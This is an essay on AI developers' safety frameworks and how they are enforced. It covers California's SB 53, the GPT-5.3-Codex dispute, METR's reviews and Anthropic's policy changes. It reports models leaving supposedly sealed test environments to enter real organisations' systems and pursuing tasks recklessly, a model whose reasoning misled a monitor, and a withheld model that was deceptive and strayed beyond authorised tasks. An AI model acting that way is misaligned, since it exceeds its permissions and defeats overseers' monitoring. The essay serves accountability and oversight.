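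Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei replied that the company needs flexibility, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, California is enforcing a weaker document than Anthropic's better-known policy.

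The EU's Code of Practice goes further for the companies that sign it. A signatory must define levels of risk for its most capable models, set criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and assign responsibility for managing it. It should not proceed with a model whose risks fail those criteria. It gives the European Commission's AI Office the framework and a report on each model, though the public may get only summaries. The AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. As in California, the company drafts its own criteria, but an EU regulator can read them in full and object.

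### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute about compliance with SB 53 concerned a coding agent. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its operators' intentions. OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place, so in the group's view it had broken its framework and therefore the law.

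OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with its framework. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitute measures of long-range autonomy because it had no definitive test.

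OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage unnoticed. But the company clarified the condition only when a model had reached the threshold, and its clarification permitted the release. OpenAI would have had to decide earlier whether autonomy mattered if it had filled in the "condition" field of Koch's control tuple. The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court itself, because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

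### Test environments that were open to the internet

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 are a clearer case of a written rule without a working control. To help judge how dangerous a model is before release, the company has it try to break into a fictional target in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. On 30 July, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

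All four incidents happened in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open, and neither company noticed. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released products, because the purpose was to measure what they could do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

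Nobody was watching closely enough to notice when that layer failed. Anthropic had built monitoring for its internal coding agents, but for tests it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. The runs in question lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the incidents either.

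Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records from runs with internet access. It found a fourth incident while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's later assessment, a wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

These were implementation gaps, because the tests were supposed to run offline and nothing ensured that they did. Someone could have found the fault by trying to load an outside web page from the test machine. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify isolation before every test, monitor runs live, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions.

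The company also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Using a second model as a guard is of limited use if the first model's reasoning can mislead it.

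Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also misread evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a regulator relying on the July account would have fixed only the network settings.

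Other safeguards had lapsed without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk for the earlier period, though not above "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists a disclosed case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. The public knows about these lapses because Anthropic reports them, so a developer that discloses fewer isn't necessarily safer.

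### What METR could and couldn't confirm

Anthropic's policy calls for regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed several. In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

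This is much less reassuring than a plain "risk was low", because an argument that rests on limited capability doesn't show that the safeguards work. The argument weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic released several after July. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and they suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

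The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research until people lose control of it. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, went further, saying that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

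*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, which differed on how near the models were to the line. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

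Both versions can be honest, since 1.97 is below 2. But METR estimated that the models' capabilities were improving at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. With that much uncertainty, a company that acts only once it is sure it has crossed a threshold of 2 would act far too late. A more cautious rule would require action whenever the company can't show that it is still below the threshold.

Readers can't check the estimates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said could have helped competitors. The article also points out that evaluators' access still depends on company policy.

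METR's terms for evaluating Anthropic's models have improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design. This is better than giving Anthropic a veto over publication, but Anthropic can still withdraw the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

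### When developers held back

In one case, a company's standards did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters reported that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. Giving up a planned release is expensive for a company in a close race, so this is good evidence that someone at OpenAI could block one.

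It is weaker evidence about the published framework, because Jain referred to "company standards", which could mean the framework or a separate internal rule for launches, and an outsider can't tell how far short the model fell. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It may have met the standard that the earlier model failed, but confirming that would require comparing both models' results against the same pass mark.

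David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to culture. A company can stop one bad model and still have staff who think its ordinary habits are unsafe.

Anthropic has also sometimes held back when no published threshold seems to have required it to. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than its systems could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only once they were fixed. But it also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should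 have.

### Changing the rule

A company can comply with its framework by changing the framework first. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy not to train a model beyond certain capabilities without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic promised a delay in the new version only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

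Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop on its own if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic likewise argues in the policy that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. It also found that the science of testing was too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company couldn't meet some of the highest safety requirements without government help.

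The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could just as easily have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. A unilateral commitment is valuable because it holds even when rivals don't cooperate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that since Anthropic can change it at any time, everything depends on trusting the company.

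The timing gives the critics some support. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* records that on 11 February Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, explaining that it had promised such reports because its models were approaching the next threshold for autonomous AI research. The new policy followed within two weeks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had judged that releasing the model was right but that the process for assigning safety levels was breaking down. Anthropic therefore dropped its commitment to stop just as that commitment was becoming likely to matter. This doesn't prove bad faith, because a company also learns most about whether a rule is workable when it is about to apply it.

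The revised policy retains the promise to publish and may even strengthen it, since it requires a report every three to six months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier practice version. Writing a report takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, while stopping a training run could make a company lose its lead.

SB 53 does little to prevent this kind of change. A developer that materially modifies its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't need permission. An auditor who checks conduct only against the current text will find that the company complied. To detect weakening, the auditor has to keep the old versions and check whether the conduct would have complied with those too.

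### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, the company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

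That reads like a decision by the company's leaders rather than the result of a rule. Amodei didn't cite a threshold that a model had crossed. The February policy's promise to delay applies only if the leaders consider catastrophic risk significant, and Anthropic's August report had rated it low. The delay also lasts until the company is satisfied, whereas a threshold-based framework would specify the conditions for ending it.

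Anthropic's policy requires it to keep a roadmap of safety improvements and gives the chief executive, the board and others a chance to veto big advances in capability. Improving protection against theft before training a more valuable model fits the policy well. But if the policy mainly tells leaders to use their judgement, the fact that they followed it is little evidence that it guided their decision, because they would also have followed it if they had started training in November.

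*Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since the company set both the original date and the new one. Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to better protect its model weights. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even this article accepts that Anthropic delayed something. METR's embedded staff could check the rest by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with the date pretraining starts, and by asking which security work had to be finished first.

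Amodei wants the law to impose limits that Anthropic has dropped from its own policy. In his June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for giving the government the power to block model releases. In the November essay, he went further and proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its unilateral promise, because a law would bind its competitors too. Under such a law, the company that profits from going ahead would also no longer decide when safeguards are good enough.
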